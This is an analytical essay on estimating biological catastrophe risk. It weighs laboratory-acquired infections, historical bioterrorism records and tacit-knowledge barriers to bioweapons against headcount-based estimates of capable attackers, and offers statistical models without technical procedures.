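The mix of pathogens matters as much as the number of infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections, six of them with *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. Both commonly cause food poisoning, and a laboratory infection with either is very unlikely to start an epidemic. SARS is more worrying because it can spread from person to person. Garbuglia and colleagues list six documented escapes of the virus from high-containment laboratories after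 the 2003 epidemic began: one in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four from a single BSL-3 laboratory in China.

All of these totals are probably too low. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, itself an attempt at a catalogue, finds that none of the earlier lists is complete, partly because they depend on laboratories reporting their own mistakes. According to GAO, people stay silent because a report can bring bad publicity and unwelcome attention from funders, and because colleagues usually assume that an infected worker was at fault.

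One of GAO's cases shows how a laboratory infection can go unrecorded. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, while helping with an experiment. CDC inspectors visited 13 days later but had no way of knowing about the infection, because the worker did not fall ill until more than six weeks after the exposure. A doctor first diagnosed flu, and a state laboratory confirmed brucellosis only in mid-April. The university did not report the infection to CDC as the law required, and when GAO investigators asked that November whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, officials did not mention it.

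Influenza caught in a laboratory is especially easy to miss because a worker could have caught it anywhere. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that assessed gain-of-function research for the US government, looked at about 100 laboratories, most of them studying seasonal influenza, and knew of no infections in 20 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, finds this hard to believe. He suggests that some infections caused no symptoms and that staff assumed other infections were caught outside work.

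Under-reporting makes the recorded level of risk too low. If laboratories report only half of their infections, the true rate is double the recorded one, which matters as much as doubling the number of laboratories. Under-reporting can also distort the trend, because a regulator that persuades more laboratories to report will see recorded accidents rise even if fewer are happening.

### Does each new laboratory add to the risk?

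In 2007 GAO told Congress that the number of BSL-4 laboratories in the United States had grown from 5 before the 2001 terrorist attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. The government had paid for much of the expansion because it wanted vaccines and treatments against biological attacks. Experts told GAO that every high-containment laboratory has a baseline risk from human error, so total risk rises with the number of laboratories. They also expected new laboratories to be more dangerous than established ones because their staff have less experience.

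If experience makes laboratories safer, the number of laboratories understates the growth in risk while many of them are new. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that 19 countries and Taiwan have BSL-4 laboratories and that four more countries are planning or building them. But general experience is not enough to prevent accidents. Most of the infected Canadian workers were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. The Texas A&M worker had long experience with tuberculosis and followed the precautions suited to it, but these were inadequate for the unfamiliar bacterium.

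GAO's conclusion about total risk is sound if new laboratories increase the amount of dangerous work. The conclusion is less clearly sound if they take over work from older buildings, or if they are kept for emergencies and little used otherwise. GAO found that many owners were building to BSL-3 standards while planning to operate at BSL-2 for some time. It suggested that the floor space in use would be a more meaningful measure than the number of BSL-4 laboratories, but found that this information was often unavailable. For estimating accidents, hours of work with each pathogen would be an even better measure.

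No agency was responsible for assessing the total risk. In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), GAO recommended that the White House name a single body to work out how many laboratories the country needed and what risks the expansion had created. National Security Staff disagreed with the recommendation in 2012, and GAO later closed it as not implemented.

Gryphon's assessment is more useful than a national total for finding where the risk lies, because it compared types of research. Its aim, according to *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), was to measure how much the risk changes when laboratories use modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses instead of naturally occurring strains. Klotz objected that the draft seemed to dismiss the danger from modified SARS and MERS viruses. Gryphon assumed that quarantine and similar measures should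 prevent a large outbreak of either, and so considered influenza the greater concern. Klotz replied that the Ebola epidemic in poor and war-torn African countries had shown how large an outbreak can become where such measures are weak.

The draft's figures also imply that a count of only high-containment laboratories would miss many that are more likely to start a pandemic. Gryphon had found no influenza infections, so it assumed for the sake of argument that three had gone unnoticed in 2,000 lab-years, a rate of 0.15%. It put the chance that such an infection would lead to a pandemic at about 0.4%, and the chance of an infection in a laboratory using SARS precautions at about 3% of that in a seasonal influenza laboratory. With these inputs, an ordinary influenza laboratory is about 33 times more likely to start a pandemic than one that studies modified bird flu under SARS precautions, though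 the modified virus could be far deadlier. Most of the ordinary laboratories operate at BSL-2, so a count of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories would leave them out.

Klotz used the same inputs to estimate about 16 expected deaths per lab-year for the modified viruses, assuming that a pandemic would kill 90 million people. That is roughly a hundredth of the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby. He thought the true number might be 50 times higher, because Gryphon assumed that a pandemic could begin only after an infected worker caused a local outbreak, a step he considered unnecessary.

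Gryphon warned that the data could not support firm estimates of absolute risk, since hardly anyone had studied how often laboratory workers make mistakes. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) later called for research to fill the gap. Others have used Gryphon's absolute figures anyway. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes from the assessment a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this research in the United States, then multiplies by four to cover the world, assuming that a quarter of the research is American. Scaling by the amount of research in this way is valid only if laboratories elsewhere are as safe as American ones, and national oversight varies widely.

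An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on this assumption of equal risk. Suppose a country has 50 laboratories, each with a 0.2% chance of an infection per year. The expected number of infections is 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. Closing 40 of the laboratories would cut the expected number by 80%.

Suppose instead that ten of the laboratories have a 1% chance each and the other 40 have none. The expected number is still 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one infection is almost unchanged at 9.6%. But closing the 40 safe laboratories would reduce the count by 80% without reducing the risk. Real laboratories lie somewhere between these extremes. Four of the six SARS escapes came from one Chinese laboratory, which suggests that risk can be heavily concentrated, but six escapes are too few to show how concentrated it usually is.

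## The objection that few capable people intend harm

People train in the life sciences to cure diseases, improve crops or understand how organisms work, and hardly any of them want mass death. A hundred more virology graduates would almost certainly include no one who would start a pandemic, so the size of the profession is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attack. Steven Pinker relied partly on this argument in his bet against Martin Rees. The course text *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* similarly says that few terrorists have considered biological agents, fewer have seriously tried to develop them, and fewer still have tried to use them.

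Even people who want to kill have reasons not to choose a biological weapon. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. They point out that an attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and that bombs, guns and chemical weapons are cheaper and more predictable for almost any purpose.

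The probabilities of these conditions multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one trained person in 10,000 wants mass death and that one in 100 of those would choose disease as the means. With Kevin Esvelt's figure of 30,000 capable people, the expected number who meet both conditions is 0.03, so there is about a 97% chance that nobody does. The objection is stronger if the capable group is smaller. Two experts gave Olvera estimates of how many Americans could misuse viral genomes, ranging from tens of thousands to fewer than 100. With 70 capable people, the chance that anyone meets both conditions is about one in 14,000.

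### The record of attacks

Past cases are the best available check on these guesses. Carus (1998) searched public sources for every case since 1900 in which someone illicitly used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. His working paper, *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, which he revised until 2001, excludes warfare between states, suicides, and health workers who poisoned patients with toxins that have medical uses.

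Carus confirmed 180 cases involving terrorists, criminals or unidentified perpetrators. Of these, 137 were threats or hoaxes. Perpetrators used an agent in only 21, and five of those cases involved terrorist groups. Only one of the five groups verifiably harmed anyone. That group, a religious commune in Oregon, gave an estimated 751 people nonfatal food poisoning in 1984, hoping to keep them from voting in a local election.

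The other main record is the *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It covers ideologically motivated plots, failed attempts and attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, described 517 events between 1990 and 2017. *Breaking taboos*, an article on why insurgents pursue these weapons, reports that only 224 of the 517 were actual uses. It also warns that the better-known Global Terrorism Database misses plots, so studies based on it can show how often groups attack but not how often they consider attacking.

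Two later analyses use updated versions of START's data: *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) and *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025). The table lists them alongside Carus's cases and the figures that *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes from Gryphon's assessment of gain-of-function research.

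| Source | Period | Biological cases counted | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carus | 1900–2000 | Confirmed uses by terrorists or criminals | 21 | No total |
| Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | Ideological attacks, attempts and plots | 123 | 19 |
| Binder | 1990–2024 | Ideological attacks and attempts only | 28 | No separate total |
| Gryphon, bioterrorism | 1972–2014 | Incidents, including hoaxes and threats | 42 | 5 |
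| Gryphon, biocrimes | 1990–2015 | Crimes | 24 | 1 |

The five deaths in the Gryphon figures were all caused by the 2001 anthrax letters, which Olvera calls the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. Tin and colleagues count 19 deaths, and their counting method may explain part of the difference. They report 980 deaths from all types of weapon up to 2020, whereas Binder finds only 546 people known to have died from the agents themselves up to 2024. Some of the 980, and perhaps some of the 19, may therefore have died from explosives or bullets in the same attacks. By any of these counts, biological terrorism has killed very few people.

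Even fewer recorded cases involve the weapons that worry Esvelt. Binder finds that every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person. About four in five of the biological events in his data never got as far as an attempt.

### How many perpetrators had training

Carus found medical or scientific expertise among the perpetrators in 23 of his 180 cases. Sixteen of those involved a physician or doctoral-level microbiologist. In another 36 cases the perpetrators had no known expertise. He could not tell whether the perpetrators had expertise in the remaining 121, but 91 of these were anthrax threats, which he thinks people without training probably made.

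Many of the people who made threats were untrained, but only one of the 21 cases of actual use involved perpetrators with no known technical training. Training therefore seems to matter, which supports part of the headcount argument. But 17 of the 23 cases with trained perpetrators were crimes, usually with personal motives such as murder or revenge, and only four were terrorism. One Japanese physician infected at least 66 people with typhoid and dysentery before his arrest in 1966, apparently out of anger at how his superiors had treated him. He was capable and intended harm, but nothing suggests that he wanted a pandemic.

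Binder also describes 541 individuals who used or pursued chemical, biological or radiological weapons between 1932 and 2024. Education is known for only 148 of them, of whom 54 had some postgraduate education and 51 some undergraduate education. Those with postgraduate education make up 36% of the people whose education is known, but only 10% of all 541. The true share probably lies between the two, because reporters are more likely to mention a suspect's doctorate than the lack of one.

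Being educated is different from being skilled with pathogens. Binder concludes that perpetrators generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. He finds that sophisticated work with biological agents has been extremely uncommon, and that the few cases were crimes involving insiders.

### When motive and ability are related

The success probability in the basic formula is that of the people who actually try. Someone who uses the average for the whole group instead needs a correction:

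**average risk per person = mean attempt rate × mean success probability + covariance**

The covariance measures whether people who are more likely to try are also more likely to succeed. It is positive if they are, negative if they are less likely to succeed, and zero if motive and ability are unrelated.

Suppose half of the 30,000 capable people would succeed in 18% of their attempts and the other half in 2%, for an average of 10%. Suppose also that capable people make an average of one attempt per million people a year. The expected number of successful attacks depends on which half makes the attempts.

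| Who makes the attempts | Covariance | Successful attacks per year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the less skilled half | Negative | 0.0006 | 1,700 years |
| Both halves equally | Zero | 0.003 | 330 years |
| Only the more skilled half | Positive | 0.0054 | 185 years |

Multiplying the averages gives the middle row in every case. If would-be attackers tend to be less skilled, this overstates the risk, here by a factor of five. If they tend to be more skilled, it understates the risk, but by at most a factor of ten when the average success probability is 10%, because nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time.

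The direction of the correction depends on who is in the group. Across the whole population it may well be positive, because a trained person who decides to kill has more reason than others to consider a biological weapon. The high share of trained people among those Carus found had actually used biological agents fits this. Within a group of virologists, the people who want mass death may be less stable or more isolated than their colleagues, and therefore less likely to finish a long project. No dataset contains enough virologists who attempted mass murder to test this.

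A narrow count reduces this error. If an author counts only people who could certainly do the work, their success probabilities cannot differ much, so the covariance is close to zero. Most people with a biology degree have almost no chance of success, so the result of counting them all depends heavily on whether the few who intend harm are among the skilled. A broad count therefore leaves more room for error, even though it may look cautious because it includes more people.

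### What an empty record can prove

No biological attack in the past 20 years has killed large numbers of people. This is evidence that such attacks are rare, and a simple calculation shows how strong it is. If they happen at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is e^(−20r). That chance falls to 5% when *r* is 0.15. A higher rate would make 20 empty years a surprise, so 15% a year is the 95% upper bound. The general rule is the one that Lipsitch and Inglesby used against Fouchier:

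**95% upper bound on the yearly rate ≈ 3 / years without an event**

A 15% bound rules out very little. Esvelt's estimate of a 1% chance a year of a deliberate release applies only once someone has publicised a suitable virus. At that rate, there would be a 82% chance, approximately, of 20 years without a release. At a rate a hundred times lower, the chance would be 99.8%. Seeing 20 years without a release should therefore barely change the mind of someone undecided between the two rates. The record does rule out the most extreme assumptions, such as Cooper's model of the Fermi paradox, which implies about 1,000 devastating releases in its first year.

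A longer record gives a tighter bound. The 35 years in START's database lower it to about 9%, and a record starting in 1900 would lower it to below 3%. But hardly anyone in 1930 could have engineered a virus, so those early years are weak evidence about today's risk. Dolnik, who studies terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, points out more generally that the absence of a mass-fatality attack so far does not rule out a future one.

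The bound also cannot distinguish rare intent from lack of ability, because twenty years without a catastrophe would be just as likely if many people had tried but lacked the skill as if skilled people had never tried. Showing that intent is rare requires data on attempts, such as Binder's count of 28 in 35 years, as well as data on catastrophes.

The upper bound for the world is 15% a year whether 800 people could carry out an attack or 30,000. The number of capable people affects only the bound for each person, which is about one in 5,300 a year for a group of 800 and one in 200,000 for a group of 30,000.

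The count begins to matter when someone projects the record onto a larger group. If the number of capable people grows tenfold and the newcomers are as dangerous as the people already counted, the upper bound also rises tenfold, to 1.5 attacks a year. The true rate could still be close to zero, but the past 20 years offer almost no reassurance about a group ten times the size. The projection requires only the ratio of the new group's size to the old one's, so Esvelt's sixfold change between his two totals would not affect it, provided that the same method produced the before and after figures.

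Growth during the 20 years has a similar effect. If the group had grown steadily from 10,000 to 30,000 people, it would have averaged 20,000, and the record would cover fewer person-years than if the group had been 30,000 throughout. The upper bound for the current year would be 22.5% instead of 15%.

### Ord's growing pool and Thorstad's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord makes this kind of projection in *The Precipice*, arguing that as more people gain access to a technique, the chance grows that one of them has "malign intent". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that the pool of people with access could become thousands or millions of times larger. He accepts that people who want global destruction are rare. He estimates a one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one from which humanity never recovers.

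In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023), also a philosopher, finds almost no argument connecting the growing pool of capable people to that number. Ord asks what will happen when the people able to create a global pandemic include members of a murderous cult or terrorist group. Thorstad replies that a question is not an argument. Ord would need to show that the spread of biotechnology will soon give such people the means to end civilisation, and evidence that a few people have the motive cannot show that.

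Thorstad is right about Ord's estimate of one in 30. A growing pool of capable people is a reason to expect more risk, but it can't establish that level of risk without an attempt rate and a probability of success, and Ord gives neither. The estimate is especially hard to support because it is for an existential catastrophe. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be among the worst attacks in history but would fall far short of that threshold.

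Thorstad's other arguments are less decisive. He disputes Ord's claim that Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. Carus describes a narrower aim, to murder large numbers of people as part of an attempt to seize control of Japan. That correction matters for estimating extinction risk, but the headcount argument about pandemics requires only a group willing to commit mass murder. Thorstad also appeals to expert consensus, quoting Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who call it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks and expect any real attack to be crude. Carus's cases suggest that calling this a myth is too strong, since he found at least two groups that did want to kill on a large scale. One, an American group called R.I.S.E., hoped to kill most of the human race so that it could start again.

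A reader replied to Thorstad that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody could have data on it yet. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the present lack of evidence as proof of safety, but it gives no reason to prefer an estimate of one in 30 over one in 3,000.

### Rare catastrophes, hidden plots and new motives

Defenders of headcounts can accept that attacks are rare and still argue that one attack could do more harm than all the others combined. They are right that a century of small attacks is poor evidence about expected harm, nearly all of which could come from an event that has never happened. The 19 deaths recorded by Tin and colleagues average about 0.6 a year. An attack that killed ten million people would add as many expected deaths even if its yearly chance were only one in 16 million. But a headcount still doesn't measure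 expected harm, which depends on how often people attempt attacks and how likely they are to succeed.

Another reply, supported by good evidence, is that the record misses plots. Oregon officials first blamed the 1984 outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and investigators did not confirm that it was deliberate until a year later, after the commune had collapsed. Carus found no evidence that the Japanese authorities knew of Aum Shinrikyo's interest in biological agents before its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Binder knows of 32 abandoned plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. He thinks many other conventional attackers may have considered unconventional weapons first without anyone finding out.

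Missing plots mean that the true attempt rate is higher than the recorded one. They do not mean that the risk of catastrophe has been higher, because they must also have failed. Binder's data contain 28 biological attacks and attempts in 35 years, none of them catastrophic, so by the same rule the upper bound on the chance that an attempt becomes a catastrophe is 3/28, or about 11%. If the true number of attempts was 280, that bound falls to about 1%. In both cases, multiplying by the yearly number of attempts gives the same upper bound of 9% a year. (Most of these perpetrators were not trying to cause a catastrophe, so neither percentage is a good estimate for someone who is.)

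If many people have tried undetected and failed for lack of skill, anything that makes the work easier will have a larger effect than one would expect from the recorded attempts.

Motives can also change. In 1985 the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins, whom Carus quotes, argued that terrorists want a lot of people watching, "not a lot of people dead." By the late 1990s the CIA believed that a newer kind of terrorist was interested in mass casualties. Carus also saw a sharp rise in criminal interest in biological agents in the 1990s, and 153 of his 180 cases date from that decade. But much of the increase consists of hoaxes, and recent cases are easier to find in news archives.

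Later evidence doesn't show a lasting rise. Binder reports that ideological events involving all these weapons have generally declined since about 2000, and that no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek examined in West Point's CTC Sentinel (2022) whether COVID-19 might have inspired imitators by showing how much damage a virus can do. They thought the pandemic might encourage apocalyptic cults and some extremists, but had probably made little difference to bioterrorism overall. Transformer notes that warnings like Dario Amodei's rest on limited evidence.

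The attempt rate can still jump. Leaving aside a cluster of reports from China in 1998, Binder finds three main surges in attacks, most of them chemical. Each was largely the work of one organisation: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. A steady rate estimated from quiet years would have missed all three, which is a good reason not to assume that intent will stay as rare as it has been. The surges are equally a problem for the headcount argument, because none of them began with a jump in the number of trained biologists.

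## The objection that capability comes in degrees and depends on organisations

A trained person who wants to cause mass death may still fail. In a headcount, people are either capable or not, but someone who attempts an attack might have a 50% chance of success, a 1% chance or almost none. That chance depends on colleagues, money and time as well as training. If most of the people counted would fail, an estimate of the danger based on the count will be too high even when the assumed attempt rate is right.

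### Skills that nobody writes down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the fullest version of this argument in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015). She studies biodefence at George Mason University and has interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She finds that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive, and that the results rarely match the investment.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the main obstacle to developing bioweapons is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and by working with others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she gives the example of biologists saying that their cells look happy. They have learned to recognise this through long practice, but they can't easily explain it to a newcomer.

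Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, use a classification by the sociologist Harry Collins to divide tacit knowledge further, into three kinds. The first is "weak" tacit knowledge, which someone could write down but nobody has. Better manuals could spread it quickly. The second is bodily skill, which each person has to practise. The third is collective knowledge, which develops among specialists from different fields who work together. It belongs to a team, so a count of individuals can't measure it.

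Expertise can also be narrower than a degree title suggests. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that skill with one pathogen is of little help with another, so a group that fails and switches to a new one largely starts again. When the Soviet Union opened a facility called Vector in the 1970s, it recruited leading civilian virologists. They needed about five years to become proficient in weapons work, even with training from specialists at another site. American scientists, who had no such teachers, told her they needed about two decades. These are recollections, and feeling proficient is a loose standard, but they are still a good reason to doubt that every virologist could succeed at a first attempt.

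Kevin Esvelt counts only people he thinks could follow a published protocol, but his critics doubt that a protocol is enough. Philip Egert makes this point in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. One of the influenza studies in ferrets took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and Egert argues that an eight-page article could not convey what the team had learned. But the study Esvelt cites on the spread of new techniques suggests that repeating an experiment is usually much faster than doing it for the first time.

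Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, studied how American analysts judge the threat. In her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* she argues that their approach is too technical. According to Angeli Patel's write-up of a talk Vogel gave in 2013, Vogel complained that analysts focus on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that the work also requires. Counts of doctorates and publications also miss tacit knowledge. In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a paper about a former production site in Kazakhstan, Vogel concludes that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to produce a militarily useful weapon.

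### Teams, managers and secrecy

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that even skilled people can fail in a badly run organisation. She looks at how managers divide the work, whether they lead by trust or fear, and whether specialists from different fields understand one another. She also considers political support, funding, foreign help and where a programme's sites are. In an earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argues that these factors hold back small programmes as well as large ones. Secrecy makes the problems worse by stopping people from sharing what they know.

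Larger teams are also harder to keep secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each member has a 10% chance per year of giving the group away, independently of the others. Someone working alone for five years has a 59% chance of staying hidden, while a team of five has only a 7% chance. If the work needs several kinds of expertise, an attacker must choose between having too few skills and running a high risk of discovery. If one person can do it alone, as Esvelt believes, this trade-off mostly disappears.

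### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and production plants, which worked on weapons under cover of civilian science, agriculture and medicine. Any count of people or laboratories would have ranked the programme among the world's most capable.

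The Soviet programme's results were uneven. Lynn Eden notes in her introduction to the reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work that the programme produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in her reply to the reviewers that by the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American programme, despite starting 20 years earlier. In its last two decades it received enormous extra resources but produced no weapons based on genetically engineered agents. She blames political interference, secrecy and the division of the work among sites that had little contact. Some directors found ways around these problems, but their advances did not spread to the rest of the programme.

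This history is good evidence that output does not rise in proportion to staff, though it is weaker evidence about how likely a small group is to fail. A small group would not have the Soviet bureaucracy, but it would also lack the laboratories and the experienced teachers who trained the staff at Vector. Freedom from bureaucracy does not guarantee success either. South Africa's political and military authorities left its programme alone, and by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account the director used that freedom to enrich himself.

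How badly these programmes failed also depends on what counts as success. Jacques Hymans, another of the reviewers, complains that the book never says clearly when a programme has succeeded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that she defined an effective weapon, though only in a footnote, as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the other three cases in her book, failed. Hymans points out that South Africa's programme did produce the assassination weapons that the government mainly wanted.

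Hymans also suspects that mass death is easier to cause than the effects an army wants, because an army needs predictable results and has to protect its own troops. He writes that an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that this was an accident and that the agent was still under development, so it was not yet a weapon. That is a fair reply in a dispute about weapons programmes, but an estimate of biological risk has to include any event that could kill tens of thousands, whether or not the agent is a finished weapon.

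Esvelt is concerned about a different case, in which someone releases a pandemic virus and has no interest in controlling it. The Soviet generals' disappointment is weak evidence about that person's chance of success, which could be higher or lower than theirs.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is a closer comparison, since it was a private group that wanted to kill large numbers of people. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 it had about 10,000 members and around two dozen properties in Japan, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Endo, who ran the biological programme, was a virologist who had first studied veterinary medicine, so a count based on virology training would have included him. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

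The cult's biological attacks nevertheless appear to have harmed nobody. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) investigated why in *Aum Shinrikyo*, interviewing former insiders, some of whom were on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the work.

The most useful comparison is with the cult's own chemical programme, whose nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*, a news report on Danzig's findings. The two programmes had the same leader and the same source of money, so poor management alone can't explain why only the chemical one worked. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig attributes the difference to biology demanding more hands-on experience than chemistry. Endo had trained with viruses, but the cult's main biological efforts involved bacteria, and Bleek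 notes that Endo had no tacit knowledge of working with them. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that expertise does not transfer easily.

Management still made things worse. Bleek describes leaders who had short attention spans and largely ignored technical difficulties. In 1990 police arrested three of them over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. It later started again. Bleek thinks so many things went wrong that fixing any one of them would probably not have been enough.

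Aum's failure shows that money, a doctoral-level scientist and a strong motive can fall short, but not that they usually do. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept. The cult also kept trying after repeated failures, and that persistence eventually led to success with nerve gas. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that Aum had the resources and stability to operate more like a state than most terrorist groups do. A group in hiding or in a war zone would have fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

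A single case is also very weak evidence about a success rate. If groups like Aum had a 90% chance of success, one in ten would still fail, and Aum could have been one of them. By the usual 95% standard, one failure rules out only success probabilities above 95%. Hardly anyone believes the true probability is close to 95%, but other evidence is needed to show that it is low.

The sample of known failures is biased too. Researchers could study Aum in detail because the police caught its leaders after the subway attack. Groups that gave up early are likely to be missing from the record, which makes failure look rarer than it is. Groups that acquired the ability but never used it are also missing, and their absence makes failure look more common than it is. A successful large-scale attack would be hard to overlook, though investigators might mistake it for a natural outbreak, as they at first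 did in Oregon.

Beliefs about how easy the work is can also influence whether anyone tries. Egert quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the deputy leader of al-Qaeda, who wrote that the group noticed biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. After his programme failed, Aum's leader speculated that such American statements were a trick to make terrorists waste their time. Public claims that tens of thousands of people could cause a pandemic might therefore lead more people to try, even if they exaggerate how many would succeed.

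### Does new technology replace skill?

All of this evidence comes from the past, and a common reply is that new tools are making old skills unnecessary. Synthetic biology, which applies engineering methods to living things, explicitly aims to make biology easier to engineer. In *What Rough Beast*, a 2009 essay, Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and a colleague called it "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". They expected it to have little effect on security in the near term and to give attackers a modest advantage in the medium term. In the long term they expected both stronger defences and new ways to cause harm.

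Jefferson and two colleagues reply that synthetic biology promises much more than it delivers in practice. They spent years attending meetings on synthetic biology and biosecurity, and discussed a draft of their findings with 23 specialists. They identify five "myths" in policy debates, by which they mean widespread and misleading assumptions that are not necessarily false. One is that synthetic biology removes the need for skill. They do not deny that there is a threat, and one of them, Filippa Lentzos, also warns about the growing number of people who work with dangerous pathogens. This warning is compatible with the view that skill is still needed, because more trained people can add to the risk even if untrained people add almost none.

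The specialists compared synthetic biology to aircraft manufacture. Standard parts make it possible to build aeroplanes systematically, but they don't enable a member of the public to build and fly one. Automation can remove the need for one skill and create a need for another.

Jefferson and colleagues also draw on studies of iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living cells. Students with biological training did most of the laboratory work, and senior academics gave the teams considerable help. One student from another field gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics. Amateur biologists had similar trouble, and the more experienced ones said one basic skill had taken weeks to master.

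These examples show that beginners need practice and help, but needing weeks of practice would not stop someone willing to spend years. The iGEM teams are also evidence that good teaching can make inexperienced people useful within a single project. Most of the observations date from before 2014, so they are a poor guide to how hard the work is now. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, though sympathetic to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, doubts her view that the barriers will survive future progress in biotechnology.

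Kits and commercial services can increase the risk by doing part of the work for people who already have some training, even if they don't turn beginners into experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that new tools, including AI, bring new problems that take new expertise to solve (summarised by George Mason University, 2024). Experiments can test whether AI systems can stand in for tacit knowledge.

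### Skill as one factor among several

In 2018 the US National Academies published a way of assessing these dangers that does not begin with a count of people. The Department of Defense had asked for it, and the result was *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*. A committee of scientists and security specialists rated each possible misuse on four factors:

- how usable the technology is
- how well the product would work as a weapon
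- what the misuse would require of the people attempting it
- how far defenders could prevent or limit the harm

The skill an attacker needs falls under the third factor, and the other three can outweigh it. Pandora Report's *NASEM Report* (2018) gives the example of altering the microbes in the human body. The committee judged that this would take a high level of expertise and would be hard to use as a weapon. Even so, it rated its concern about the technology medium-high and its concern about defences high, and expected the overall danger to grow.

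The committee also concluded that synthetic biology widens the range of people who could attempt to make a weapon and shortens the time they would need, which supports part of the headcount argument. But it rates each kind of misuse separately, so its ratings do not assume that a single group of people is capable of all of them. Esvelt makes a similar distinction when he gives separate totals for easier and harder viruses. The committee's ratings are judgements such as "medium" and "high", so nobody can multiply them by an attempt rate to estimate the expected number of attacks.

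### An effective count

An effective count keeps the arithmetic of a headcount but allows for degrees of capability. It weights each person by success probability, so ten people with a 10% chance each count as one:

**effective count = sum of everyone's success probabilities**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 specialists each have a 10% chance of success and 100,000 people with general training each have a 0.1% chance. The specialists contribute 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 to the effective count, and the generalists contribute 100,000 × 0.001 = 100, for a total of 200. If everyone is equally likely to try, each group accounts for half the risk.

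A headcount of the 1,000 specialists leaves out the generalists, who account for half the risk. A headcount of all 101,000 people includes everyone but doesn't show that the specialists, about 1% of the total, account for the other half. Someone who applied the specialists' 10% to all 101,000 would get an effective count of 10,100, about 50 times too high.

The effective count also responds to changes that a headcount cannot register:

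| Change | Specialists | Everyone | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 101,000 | 200 |
| 10% more specialists | 1,100 | 101,100 | 210 |
| 10% more generalists | 1,000 | 111,000 | 210 |
| Generalists' chances double | 1,000 | 101,000 | 300 |
| Everyone's chances halve | 1,000 | 101,000 | 100 |

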